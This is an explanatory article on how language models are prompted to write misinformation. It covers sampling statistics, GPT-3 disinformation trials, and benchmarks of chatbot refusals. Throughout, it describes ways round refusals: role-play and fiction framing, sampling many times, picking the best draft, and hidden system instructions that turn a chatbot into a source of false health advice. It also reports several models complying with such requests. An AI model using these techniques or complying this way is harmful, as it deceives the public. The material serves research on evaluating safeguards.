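# Adversarial prompting of language models to produce convincing misinformation

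## Typical, adversarial and rare behaviour in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, including many for falsehoods meant to fool the public. This training works better on some models than on others. Even a model that refuses a plain request may write the falsehood when someone rewords the request, sends it many times, or keeps only the best draft.

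*Misinformation* is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it, and *disinformation* is such content that someone makes or spreads to deceive. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. One of their cases is a false voting date for a particular area. If a chatbot gets the date wrong by accident, the result is misinformation, and the error is usually called a hallucination, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as inaccurate or misleading information "presented as factual". If a campaigner asks for the wrong date and posts it to keep voters at home, the result is disinformation. The two texts may be identical, so nobody can tell the user's intent from the text alone.

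### From a prompt to an answer

A prompt is the text that a user submits. The model breaks it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In a process called *sampling*, the software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and all the tokens before it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula. A prompt thus determines a probability distribution over an enormous number of possible answers, and the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a news story on another.

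*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random the draw is. The model first gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$. The software divides every score by the temperature $T$ and only then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of $T=1$, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%. At $T=0.5$ the unlikely token's probability falls to about one in 10,000, and at $T=2$ it rises to about 9%. At $T=0$, a limiting case, the software always takes the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

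Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how this affects refusals. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start off the random draw). Another model acted as the *judge*, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful, false or convincing, and labelled each answer a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature zero, 5 to 12% of requests still changed label between seeds, partly because of rounding differences in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent. At temperature 1, 13 to 24% did. The compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1 despite the greater randomness, and Larsen suspects that the text there was often too incoherent to count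 as an answer. Six of the 30 misinformation requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same label, but 30 requests are too few to say much about that category.

A newly trained model often produces undesirable text, as Dorman and colleagues point out, and safety training lowers the probability of that text by pushing it into the *tail*, the rare and extreme part of the distribution. The exponential in the formula above is never zero, so at temperature 1 every possible answer keeps some probability. In practice, it matters whether a harmful answer has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion trillion, but a refusal looks the same in both cases. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a model's output is a mixture of a well-behaved part and a sufficiently distinct badly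 behaved part, then some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour, however rare training has made it.

Many systems also exclude some of the least probable tokens directly. Williams and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but, where the model allowed it, restricted each draw to the 40 most probable tokens and to those that together carried 95% of the probability. Under those settings, a model cannot produce an answer that needs an excluded token, but it will occasionally produce that answer without the limits. A failure rate therefore depends on the sampling settings and any filters the company adds, as well as on the model, which is easy to forget when comparing two studies of the same model.

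*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the *elicitation probability* of a prompt as the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Each answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, but the elicitation probability can be anything from zero to one. A prompt that the model has refused every time so far may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

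### Attacks, and what counts as one

*Adversarial prompting* means wording or framing a request so that a model does something it would normally decline to do, or does a task better than it normally would. Two well-known styles are role-play and a professional pretext. Better performance matters for misinformation because a model that agrees to write a false news story may still write a dull one.

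A *jailbreak* is an adversarial prompt that gets past a refusal. Official glossaries define the word more loosely. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise refers to prompts designed to bypass safeguards. These definitions include failed attempts, so it makes sense to report that 3% of jailbreaks worked. Under the narrower definition every jailbreak works, so the interesting number is how many attempts it took to find one. Jones and colleagues use the looser sense when they write of "failed jailbreaks".

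The *compliance rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils instead of refusing or correcting. Users need a jailbreak only when a model refuses, and Williams and colleagues found that most of the 13 models they tested broadly complied with plain requests for election disinformation. Studies of refusals measure the compliance rate, but studies of readers are needed to measure how often the resulting texts are convincing. If a model fulfils one request in ten, and one in twenty of the resulting texts would deceive a reader, a single request has a one-in-200 chance of producing a convincing falsehood.

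### What "convincing" can mean

A text may be convincing in the sense that it passes as human-written. Williams and colleagues call this "humanness" and measure it by asking readers whether a person or a machine wrote the text. This matters to someone running a network of fake accounts, because an account that readers recognise as a machine is of little use, whatever it posts.

Text can also be convincing if readers judge it credible. Experimenters measure this by asking how believable, accurate or trustworthy an article seems, usually on a rating scale. They need not ask who wrote it, because a reader can be sure that software wrote a weather report and still trust it completely.

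The text may also change what a reader believes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines persuasion as influence that uses communication to change someone's beliefs, by rational argument, emotional appeal or appeal to authority. To measure it, an experimenter has to ask people about the claim itself and compare their answers with their earlier ones, or with those of a group that never saw the text. This test is the most demanding and the closest to the harm people worry about, but persuasion is also the easiest effect to assume without evidence. An angry, misspelled comment under a news story may convince every reader that a human wrote it and still change no one's mind. Fluent propaganda can seem credible mainly to people who already agreed with it, so that it gets high ratings but barely changes beliefs. A result about authorship is therefore weak evidence about persuasion, and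 a model's compliance rate is no evidence about it.

### Routes to an untypical answer

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the distribution of inputs people send to a model from the distribution of outputs the model gives to any one input. Each has a tail of rare cases, and a user can deliberately search either one.

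Most requests that people would think of typing have a tiny probability of eliciting convincing misinformation, but a few unusual prompts have a large one. Using one of these prompts changes the whole distribution of answers, so text that was rare under the plain request becomes common, and one or two samples are enough to produce it.

Sending the same prompt many times makes a rare output more likely to appear at least once, without changing the distribution the outputs are drawn from. If the elicitation probability is $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent draws is $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is one in 10,000, a single draw almost always fails, but 30,000 draws produce at least one success about 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues found that models that looked safe when sampled once per request gave harmful answers to many more of the same requests when sampled thousands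 of times, without any jailbreak.

*Selection* means generating several outputs and keeping the best. Even if the model complies every time, really good outputs are rare. The chance that the best of $k$ drafts ranks in the top 1% of the model's outputs for quality is $1-0.99^k$, or 10% for ten drafts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. Unlike plain repetition, selection needs a judge. A propagandist who picks drafts by taste will get the ones they like best, which may not be the ones readers would prefer.

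Selection also affects how to interpret experiments. According to Williams and colleagues, Kreps and colleagues had versions of GPT-2 write 300 outputs in an early study, and the credibility ratings are for the best of them. The ratings fairly represent what an operator with some time could publish, but not what the model usually wrote.

In practice people combine these methods, and the gains multiply. Suppose a plain request has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000. A user would need about 300,000 draws for a 95% chance of at least one success. If rewording raises the probability to one in 100, about 300 draws are enough, which a person could make by hand in an afternoon or with a script in a few minutes.

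### One in a million, a million times

Small probabilities stop being reassuring when the number of queries is large. Suppose that people send a model a million queries in a day and that each has, independently, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers is $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.000001 = 1$. The chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

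The average number of harmful answers per day is different from the chance of at least one. With an average of one, about 37% of days will have no harmful answer, another 37% will have exactly one, and the remaining 26% will have two or more, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. Angell and colleagues use this example in a footnote but put that chance at about 1. They multiply the number of queries by the probability of a harmful answer, which works only while the product is well below one. Their broader point still holds, since the chance reaches 95% at three million queries a day.

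Real queries differ in how likely they are to elicit a failure. For a batch in which query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, Jones and colleagues write the chance of at least one failure as $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, which is one minus the chance that no query fails. If one query in the million is certain to fail and the rest cannot fail, the expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of at least one is 100%. Dependence between queries can instead lower that chance. If a working jailbreak circulates on one day in a thousand and produces a thousand harmful answers that day, the average is again one a day, but 999 days out of 1,000 have no harmful answers.

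Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. If a model fails on one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of showing any failure, but a billion queries in a day will produce about 1,000 failures. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, describes a jailbreaking technique that looks useless over thousands of test attempts but works after a million attempts in real use.

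### What a clean test rules out

If an event has not occurred in $n$ cases, and $n$ is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$. This is an old rule in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations.

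The 3 in the rule is $-\ln(0.05)$, which is 2.996, rounded up. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest failure rate consistent with a clean run at the 5% level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution as $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the 5%. For large $n$ this is close to $-\ln(0.05)/n$, or about $3/n$. With 300 clean trials, the rule gives 1% and the exact formula gives 0.99%. With ten trials, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%, which is why the rule requires a minimum number of trials.

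At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But a model that fails once in 200 answers would pass such a test 22% of the time, and an operator who then drew 300 answers of their own would have a 78% chance of getting at least one failure they could use. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

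Even this bound depends on how the trials were run and judged. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence about the harms of medical treatment, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. For a language model, that thoroughness depends on the judge. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers, 300 clean trials rule out only rates above about 2%. The trials must also be independent. At temperature zero, 300 answers to one prompt are nearly identical, so they provide little more evidence than a single answer.

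The bound's most important assumption is that the trials are drawn from the distribution of interest. Three hundred sampled answers to one prompt bound that prompt's elicitation probability, whereas one answer to each of 300 randomly chosen prompts bounds the average over the population of prompts. That average can be low even when the worst case is terrible. If one prompt in 1,000 always works, a random sample of 300 will include no such prompt about 74% of the time, but a user who has found one will succeed on every try. Three hundred plain requests do not bound the elicitation probability under adversarial prompting. Jones and colleagues assume for their forecasts that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They write that developers can get closer to this by testing on queries from a limited public trial, but that such data cannot capture later changes in what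 people ask.

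## Trials by expert operators on GPT-2 and GPT-3

The first people to test language models as disinformation writers had little trouble with refusals, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave them, whether it was a recipe or a conspiracy theory. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in mid-2020. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021). OpenAI's main safeguard was to control access. It held back the full GPT-2 at first and opened GPT-3 only to users it had vetted. Those users mainly struggled to get text good enough to publish.

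### Six tasks

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University ran the broadest of these trials. Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova published it in May 2021 as *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. OpenAI gave them free access to GPT-3, and they tried it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

"Narrative reiteration" means writing many short messages on one theme. The researchers gave GPT-3 some tweets to imitate, and it wrote new ones denying climate change. This was its best task, and it needed little human help. Tweets suit the model because errors become more likely as a text gets longer. Infosecurity Magazine (2021) reported a later demonstration in which the researchers used five tweets about the US election in the style of QAnon, a conspiracy theory built around an anonymous poster called Q, and added a few state names and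 hashtags. One of the new messages mentioned an aide to Hillary Clinton who was not in the prompt, so the model evidently drew on what it had learned about QAnon in training.

"Narrative elaboration" means writing a medium-length story from a headline. The team used headlines from the *Epoch Times*, the *Global Times* and the *New York Times*, and built a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to judge whether each story matched its outlet's style. Only 52% of GPT-3's *New York Times* stories matched, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three outlets. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, an older model, by training it further on a small set of articles, and it scored much higher than GPT-3 had with just a headline. Lohn, who discussed the results in an interview on CSET's website, said the extra training took half an hour. The classifier's results don't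 show whether readers would believe the stories. The team also found that neutral headlines led to more varied and less consistent stories than extreme ones, so extreme headlines give better control over the output.

For "narrative manipulation", GPT-3 rewrote five Associated Press stories with a strong slant for or against their subject. The rewrites scored lower for authenticity than the originals. CSET rated the performance reasonable but acknowledged that the study was small. Lohn's interviewer thought the results were often vague new stories on a similar theme.

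"Narrative seeding" means inventing the start of a new conspiracy theory. GPT-3 did this by imitating Q's messages, which are vague and sometimes nonsensical, so it still sounded like Q when its writing became incoherent. Vice reported that the researchers did not show GPT-3's messages to the public, for ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether QAnon's followers would have accepted them.

"Narrative wedging" targets members of a particular group, often racial or religious, with messages meant to deepen divisions. With a person refining the prompts, the model produced targeted messages in minutes, often with stereotypes and racist language. The researchers themselves judged the messages credible. They measured whether the text changed readers' views only for the sixth task, "narrative persuasion".

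### The survey on Afghanistan and China

The survey asked Americans whether the US should withdraw its remaining troops from Afghanistan and whether it should impose sanctions on China. GPT-3 wrote short arguments for and against each policy, and the researchers chose which ones to use. Participants read some of these arguments, rated how convincing they were and gave their own position. The team then compared these positions with a control group's. According to CSET, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they saw five short messages.

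Reports of the survey differ on the numbers. Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, gives a sample of 1,171 people, while Infosecurity Magazine's report on a talk by two of the researchers gives around 1,700. Breaking Defense reports that readers of the anti-sanctions messages were 50% more likely than the control group to oppose sanctions. The researchers' own summary reports a doubling, which is probably the better figure. Dunhill also reports that participants found the statements at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, and 70% when they already agreed. On one issue, the messages made readers 54% more likely to take the side the messages supported. Dunhill's article wrongly describes GPT-3 as freely available, so its figures deserve some caution.

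These figures are all ratios, so their importance depends on the starting level. If opposition doubles from 10% to 20%, one person in ten has changed position, but if it doubles from 40% to 80%, four in ten have. Still, even a 50% increase is large for five tweet-length messages.

The CSET survey did not compare GPT-3's messages with human-written ones, so five arguments from a competent press officer might have worked just as well. In a later experiment, summarised by Stanford HAI (2024), Goldstein and colleagues compared GPT-3's articles with real foreign propaganda and examined what human selection added. Participants in the CSET survey answered soon after reading the messages, and Musser said that nobody knew how long the effect would last.

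The messages were also arguments about policy, and someone could honestly hold most of the opinions in them. One example in the slides *Disinformation at Scale* (Lohn and Musser, 2021) opposes sanctions because they would make it harder to cooperate with China on climate change. The survey is therefore good evidence that text from a model can shift political opinions, at least briefly, but only indirect evidence that it can make people believe something false.

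### The human-machine team

The report calls its working method a human-machine team. An operator writes a prompt, reads the model's drafts, discards or corrects the bad ones, and improves the prompt. Musser said the best results came from "rapidly iterating feedback loops between a human and a model".

In one trial, GPT-3 wrote a news story about a 2020 protest in Washington and called the president "Mayor Trump". The researchers corrected mistakes of this kind and passed the story around their office, where most colleagues had difficulty telling whether a person or a machine had written it. The corrections were necessary because a single mistake like "Mayor Trump" is enough to reveal that a machine wrote the story.

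The researchers did not think any system of the time could fully replace the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran a disinformation campaign during the 2016 US election. But they imagined managers instructing a machine instead of supervising writers, then "select[ing] the most promising results for distribution" (quoted in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI*, 2021).

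The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) praised the research but argued that GPT-3's tweets needed heavy curation, that its articles were useless for deceiving anyone, and that a troll farm could get its lies more cheaply from people. The criticism is right about curation but too harsh on the articles, which CSET rated fairly well, though mostly without asking readers. Musser (2023) later calculated the costs in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*.

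Musser supposes that a propagandist earns a wage $w$ per hour and writes $L$ posts an hour, so that each post costs $w/L$. With a model, the same person can prompt for and review $\alpha L$ drafts an hour. Each draft also costs a small amount $IC$ in computing, and a share $p$ of the drafts is usable, perhaps after a light edit. The team is cheaper whenever

$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L}+IC\right)\frac{1}{p}<\frac{w}{L}$$

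Computing costs so little that this is roughly the condition $\alpha>1/p$. If checking a draft is four times as fast as writing a post, about one draft in four has to be usable.

Musser used press reports on Russian operations to estimate wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an average of about $0.44 per human-written post. He put the computing cost of a draft at about a cent. If reviewing a draft is four times as fast as writing a post ($\alpha=4$), each reviewed draft costs about $0.12. A finished post then costs $0.24 if half of the drafts are usable, but $1.20 if only one in ten is, which is more than writing by hand. Musser was unsure how much time reviewing saves, so he let $\alpha$ vary from 2 to 10. He found that a model starts to save money when roughly 25% of its outputs are usable, so a model can be hit-or-miss, as The Next Web complained,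 and still be worth using. A highly reliable model could cut the cost of writing by up to 70%.

### Why the authors called it a low-end estimate

CSET describes the results as "a low-end estimate of what systems like GPT-3 can offer". Real adversaries could have more money and technical skill, and they would not share the researchers' ethical limits. They could also publish messages in huge numbers and see which ones spread, while the researchers had to guess what would work.

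This reasoning is convincing for the quality and quantity of text that a determined group could produce. It is weaker for the survey, because respondents are asked to read each message, while people on social media scroll past most of what they see. Five messages in a real feed might have a smaller effect than five in a survey, even if a better-funded team wrote them.

### Examples instead of retraining

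Eight months before the CSET report, McGuffie and Newhouse tested how well GPT-3 could write extremist text (*The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, 2020). Their terrorism research centre, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had already studied GPT-2.

The centre had collected many full-length manifestos by white supremacist killers and trained GPT-2 on them for 10 to 12 hours, using a modest rented computer. The retrained model answered most prompts with convincingly radical text, but everything it wrote sounded like a manifesto. It was also hard to convert to another ideology, since an operator who wanted Islamist propaganda would have had to start again with different texts.

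GPT-3 needed only a few examples of the desired text at the start of the prompt, a method called *few-shot prompting*. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples and a one-shot prompt contains one. The examples become part of the text that the model continues, so they change the probability of every token that follows without altering the model's parameters, and the effect ends with the prompt. An operator can change the ideology of the output by swapping the examples, which takes seconds and no technical knowledge.

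The clearest demonstration used questions about QAnon. Without examples, GPT-3 gave neutral and mostly factual answers, including that there was no evidence that Q was a military intelligence official. When McGuffie and Newhouse put three slanted questions and answers before the same questions, GPT-3 gave the answers of a QAnon believer and identified Q as an insider.

The model copied some of this from the examples. One of the three described Q as a government insider, and the model repeated the description word for word. But other answers included parts of the conspiracy theory that were not in the examples, such as false claims about vaccines. The model had learned both the facts about QAnon and the beliefs of its followers, and the examples determined which it wrote.

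The same method worked on other kinds of text. GPT-3 continued extremist forum threads in the voices of several users, which the retrained GPT-2 could not have done. Given two real antisemitic posts in Russian, it wrote more in Russian from English descriptions. These had more grammatical errors than its English text but were still understandable. It also produced manifestos for several ideologies from one paragraph of a killer's manifesto.

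McGuffie and Newhouse judged these texts themselves, checking for features that research links to radicalisation, such as a strong group identity. They did not show the texts to readers, and recommended a survey as a next step. They also pointed out that extremists may be a difficult audience, since people who distrust everyone may come to distrust anonymous posts.

### Possible with effort, but how often?

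A single good example is enough to show that a model can succeed, but neither trial shows how often the models do, because that requires counting the failures too. If a report prints one excellent tweet, the model may have written two drafts or 200. Lohn and Musser openly label the examples in their slides "Selected Results", so the examples cannot be used to estimate a success rate. The same caution applies to the curated GPT-2 news stories in *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), by Kreps and colleagues.

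McGuffie and Newhouse took more care to avoid cherry-picking, printing only text from the first or second attempt at a prompt. This rules out a search through hundreds of drafts, but the success rate could still be very low. A prompt that works on only about 2.5% of attempts has a 5% chance of at least one success in two tries, so one good result within two attempts is compatible with a rate that low at the usual 95% level. Several good results would be stronger evidence, but the researchers also chose which prompts to print.

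Later work has overcome several of the limits that these researchers described. Lohn and Musser estimated in 2021 that running GPT-3 on rented hardware cost about two cents per tweet. At that price, writing 1% of all Twitter posts would have cost about $65 million a year, affordable for a powerful state but not for an individual hacker. By 2023, according to Musser, OpenAI was charging about a twelfth as much per token for GPT-4, a much better model. Lohn and Musser also estimated that posting 1% of all tweets would have taken about 350,000 accounts, a number that cheaper text does not reduce. This is one reason the CSET team advised platforms to look for fake accounts instead of trying to recognise machine-written text.

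Access has widened too. Buchanan predicted in 2021 that open versions of GPT-3 would appear, and by 2023 Musser was treating open models as a normal option for propagandists. Musser found that a company gains little by monitoring its own users for disinformation when they can switch to an unmonitored model. Operators also no longer need carefully chosen examples, since plain requests were enough for most of the models Williams and colleagues tested.

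## Tests of whether safety-trained models refuse to write disinformation

By 2023 developers were training their chatbots to refuse some requests, so a propagandist had to get past the refusal before the quality of the text mattered. Researchers test these refusals by asking a model to write text that presents well-known false claims as true, then counting how often it complies. Compliance rates have ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the wording of the request.

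### Six chatbots, 90 requests each

*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, 2026) tested six chatbots with the same 90 requests in late November 2025. The requests covered six false health claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that sunscreen causes cancer. A third of the requests asked for the disinformation directly, a third gave the model a role to play (*characterisation*), and a third presented the text as fiction (*fictionalisation*).

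The testers used the public websites with default settings, so they tested whole products, including any filters a company had put around its model. They started a new conversation for every request. Two reviewers labelled the answers independently and never disagreed. They counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

| Chatbot (model) | Direct, of 30 | Characterisation, of 30 | Fictionalisation, of 30 | Total, of 90 |
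|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 | 54 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 | 60 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 | 66 |

ChatGPT and Claude never wrote disinformation, while the other four chatbots did so for 60 to 73% of the requests. Gemini refused all 30 direct requests but complied with 58 of the 60 indirect ones, so a test using only direct requests would have rated it as safe as Claude.

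Modi's explanation is that Gemini's safeguard reacts more to the phrasing of a request than to its substance. An earlier experiment on older models fits this explanation. Schlicht (2024), in *Evaluating the propensity of generative AI for producing harmful disinformation*, first asked GPT-4o, Copilot and Gemini whether each of 50 false claims was correct. In 149 of the 150 answers, the chatbot rejected the claim or declined to answer. Although the chatbots did not lack the facts, they then wrote disinformation in response to 29 to 69% of requests that gave them a role to play.

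Indirect requests don't always work better than direct ones. Grok complied with 19 of the 30 direct requests but only 10 of the 30 that gave it a role. The choice of role may matter. Schlicht compared four roles and found that the chatbots complied 69% of the time when the role had an innocent reason for inventing things, but only 16% of the time when it was openly hostile. A badly chosen role may make a request look more suspicious than a direct request would.

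The order of the four failing chatbots in the table means little. Chance could easily explain the gap between Grok's 54 and Copilot's 60, and the totals depend on the mix of requests. Someone who wants disinformation will use whichever style works best on a given chatbot. When each chatbot is judged by the style that works best on it, Gemini is the worst of the six at 100%, followed by Meta AI at 93%, and Copilot and Grok at 83% each.

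### What zero out of 90 rules out

Ninety requests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3.3% at the 95% confidence level, by the $3/n$ rule. A model that fails on one request in 50 would have no failures in 90 requests about 16% of the time.

Even the 3.3% is only a rough guide, because the rule assumes that the requests tested were drawn independently from the requests of interest. Modi's requests cover six claims in three styles, or 18 combinations, with an average of five requests each. If a chatbot's answer depends almost entirely on the claim and the style, further requests in the same combination add little information. The effective sample is then closer to 18 than to 90, and for a sample of 18 the exact formula gives an upper limit of 15%.

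The requests are also not a random sample of what propagandists would send. All were in English and came from a benchmark that several of the same researchers published in early 2024. Developers have had time to train their models to refuse these requests, though there is no evidence that any did.

Gemini's results show that a compliance limit estimated from one style of request is a poor guide to another style. None of its 30 answers to direct requests contained disinformation, which gives an upper limit of about 10% on its compliance rate. That limit may well be right for direct requests, but Gemini complied every time it was given a role to play during the same four days. The evidence for ChatGPT and Claude is better because they also passed both indirect styles, but they could still comply with a style that Modi did not try.

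### Changes since 2023

*Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024) describes the original benchmark, which began in September 2023. The researchers asked five chatbots for 40 blog posts each, half claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer and half that an alkaline diet cures cancer. ChatGPT wrote all 40, Google's Bard wrote 37, and HuggingChat, running Meta's Llama 2, wrote 36. Generating these 113 posts took less than two hours. They contained invented testimonials from patients and doctors, and most of their references were fabricated. Copilot and Claude 2 refused all 40 direct requests, and another 80 that used role-play or fiction.

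Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on GPT-4 at the time, so Copilot's refusals probably came from something Microsoft had added. Claude's refusals seem to have come from the model itself, because it refused on two websites and Llama 2 wrote the posts on one of them.

When Menz and colleagues retested Copilot 12 weeks later, in December 2023, it now wrote both kinds of cancer post without a jailbreak. It also wrote posts claiming that vaccines cause autism and that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The researchers could not tell whether Microsoft had weakened Copilot's safeguard on purpose.

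Modi correctly reports that Copilot went from refusing every direct request in September 2023 to fulfilling 47% of them in November 2025, but the change happened within 12 weeks in 2023, not gradually over two years. Copilot may even have recovered a little since. The December 2023 test was small and showed only that Copilot would write the posts, not how often, so there is no earlier rate to compare with the 47%.

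Google's chatbot got better at refusing direct requests but became easier to jailbreak on three health claims. Modi counts Gemini as improved because its predecessor, Bard, complied with direct requests in 2023 and Gemini refused them all in 2025. But in the winter of 2023–24, Gemini Pro, the model Google was then using, refused to write about vaccines and autism, hydroxychloroquine, or sugar causing cancer, even when Menz and colleagues tried to jailbreak it. By 2025, Gemini complied with all 30 role-play requests, which covered those same three claims.

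ChatGPT improved over the two years. In September 2023 it wrote all 40 posts, by December it needed a jailbreak for the same two claims, and in 2025 it produced nothing that Modi's reviewers counted as disinformation. Claude refused everything in both studies, but not in other tests from the same period.

### Tone, hidden instructions and target readers

Some of those tests varied the tone of the request. For *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025) asked four older OpenAI models, from davinci-002 to GPT-4, to write social media posts in the voice of an invented character who enjoys spreading disinformation. They used polite, neutral and rude versions of the same request. Two of the researchers checked all 19,800 posts by hand.

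| Model | Polite | Neutral | Rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 78% | 67% | 59% |
| davinci-003 | 90% | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 77% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 99% | 94% |

The newest model was the most compliant. The older models may have seemed less compliant partly because they were less able to follow the instructions, since the researchers counted both refusals and accurate posts as failures to produce disinformation.

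Tone had a large effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the effect largely disappeared when the model's standing instructions described it as helpful. It then complied with 94% of the rude requests too. The researchers used only one wording for each tone, and the rude wording also expressed impatience. The experiment shows that a small change in wording can cut a compliance rate by two thirds, but it is weaker evidence that politeness itself is the cause.

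Standing instructions can do much more damage than that. A business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can give it instructions that apply to every conversation and that users normally never see. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, instructed five models to answer health questions wrongly in an authoritative, scientific tone. They asked each model ten ordinary health questions, twice each. Of the 100 answers, 88 were false. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so eight times.

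In this design, a person who only wants to know whether a vaccine is safe can get a confident false answer because a third party configured the chatbot to give one. RT's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation* also identified three public chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store that appeared to work this way and gave false answers to 97% of questions. The researchers had searched for suspicious chatbots, so the results don't show how common they are in the store.

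Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, tested whether a model is more likely to write a false story when the request describes a particular reader. They gave eight models 324 false narratives, mostly taken from fact-checkers' collections, and asked for news stories in English, Russian, Portuguese or Hindi. Some requests named no audience, while others described one of 150 invented readers by country, generation and political leaning. The models produced about 1.6 million texts, three for each request.

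The researchers count any fluent story without a warning as a jailbreak, even when the request was plain, so their "jailbreak rate" is a compliance rate. It was already 78.2% when the request specified no reader, and rose to 82.2% when it did. The increase was largest for Google's Gemma, from 53.5% to 63.6%, while Llama became slightly less compliant. The rate rose by almost eight percentage points in English and hardly at all in Hindi. The requests that specified a reader also contained extra instructions about being specific and using cultural references, which may account for some of the difference.

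Anthropic's model in this study, again Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the story without a warning for about 52% of the requests that named no reader. This is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores of Claude 2 in 2023 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The models and the means of access differed, since Leite and colleagues used Anthropic's API rather than its website. Their narratives also covered topics far beyond health, and in some requests they did not mention that the story was false.

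Refusal rates can vary considerably by subject. Leite and colleagues found that the models refused most often when a narrative concerned religion, health or crime, and least often when it concerned justice or the economy. If the same is true of newer models, tests that use only famous health myths make chatbots look safer than they are. The pattern can also reverse when a company restricts a subject. Gemini complied with 6% of political requests but 65% of health requests when Schlicht tested it two months before the 2024 US election, while Google was limiting its answers about politics.

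### Asking again after a refusal

Most of these tests treat each request separately, but a real user who gets a refusal can try something else. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore made up to four attempts to get each model to comply, stopping as soon as it did. They first asked directly for a realistic statement supporting a false medical claim. If the model refused, they presented the statement as fiction, then gave the model a role, and finally tried the same role in a new conversation. They tested the models in February and March 2025 and published the results in November 2026.

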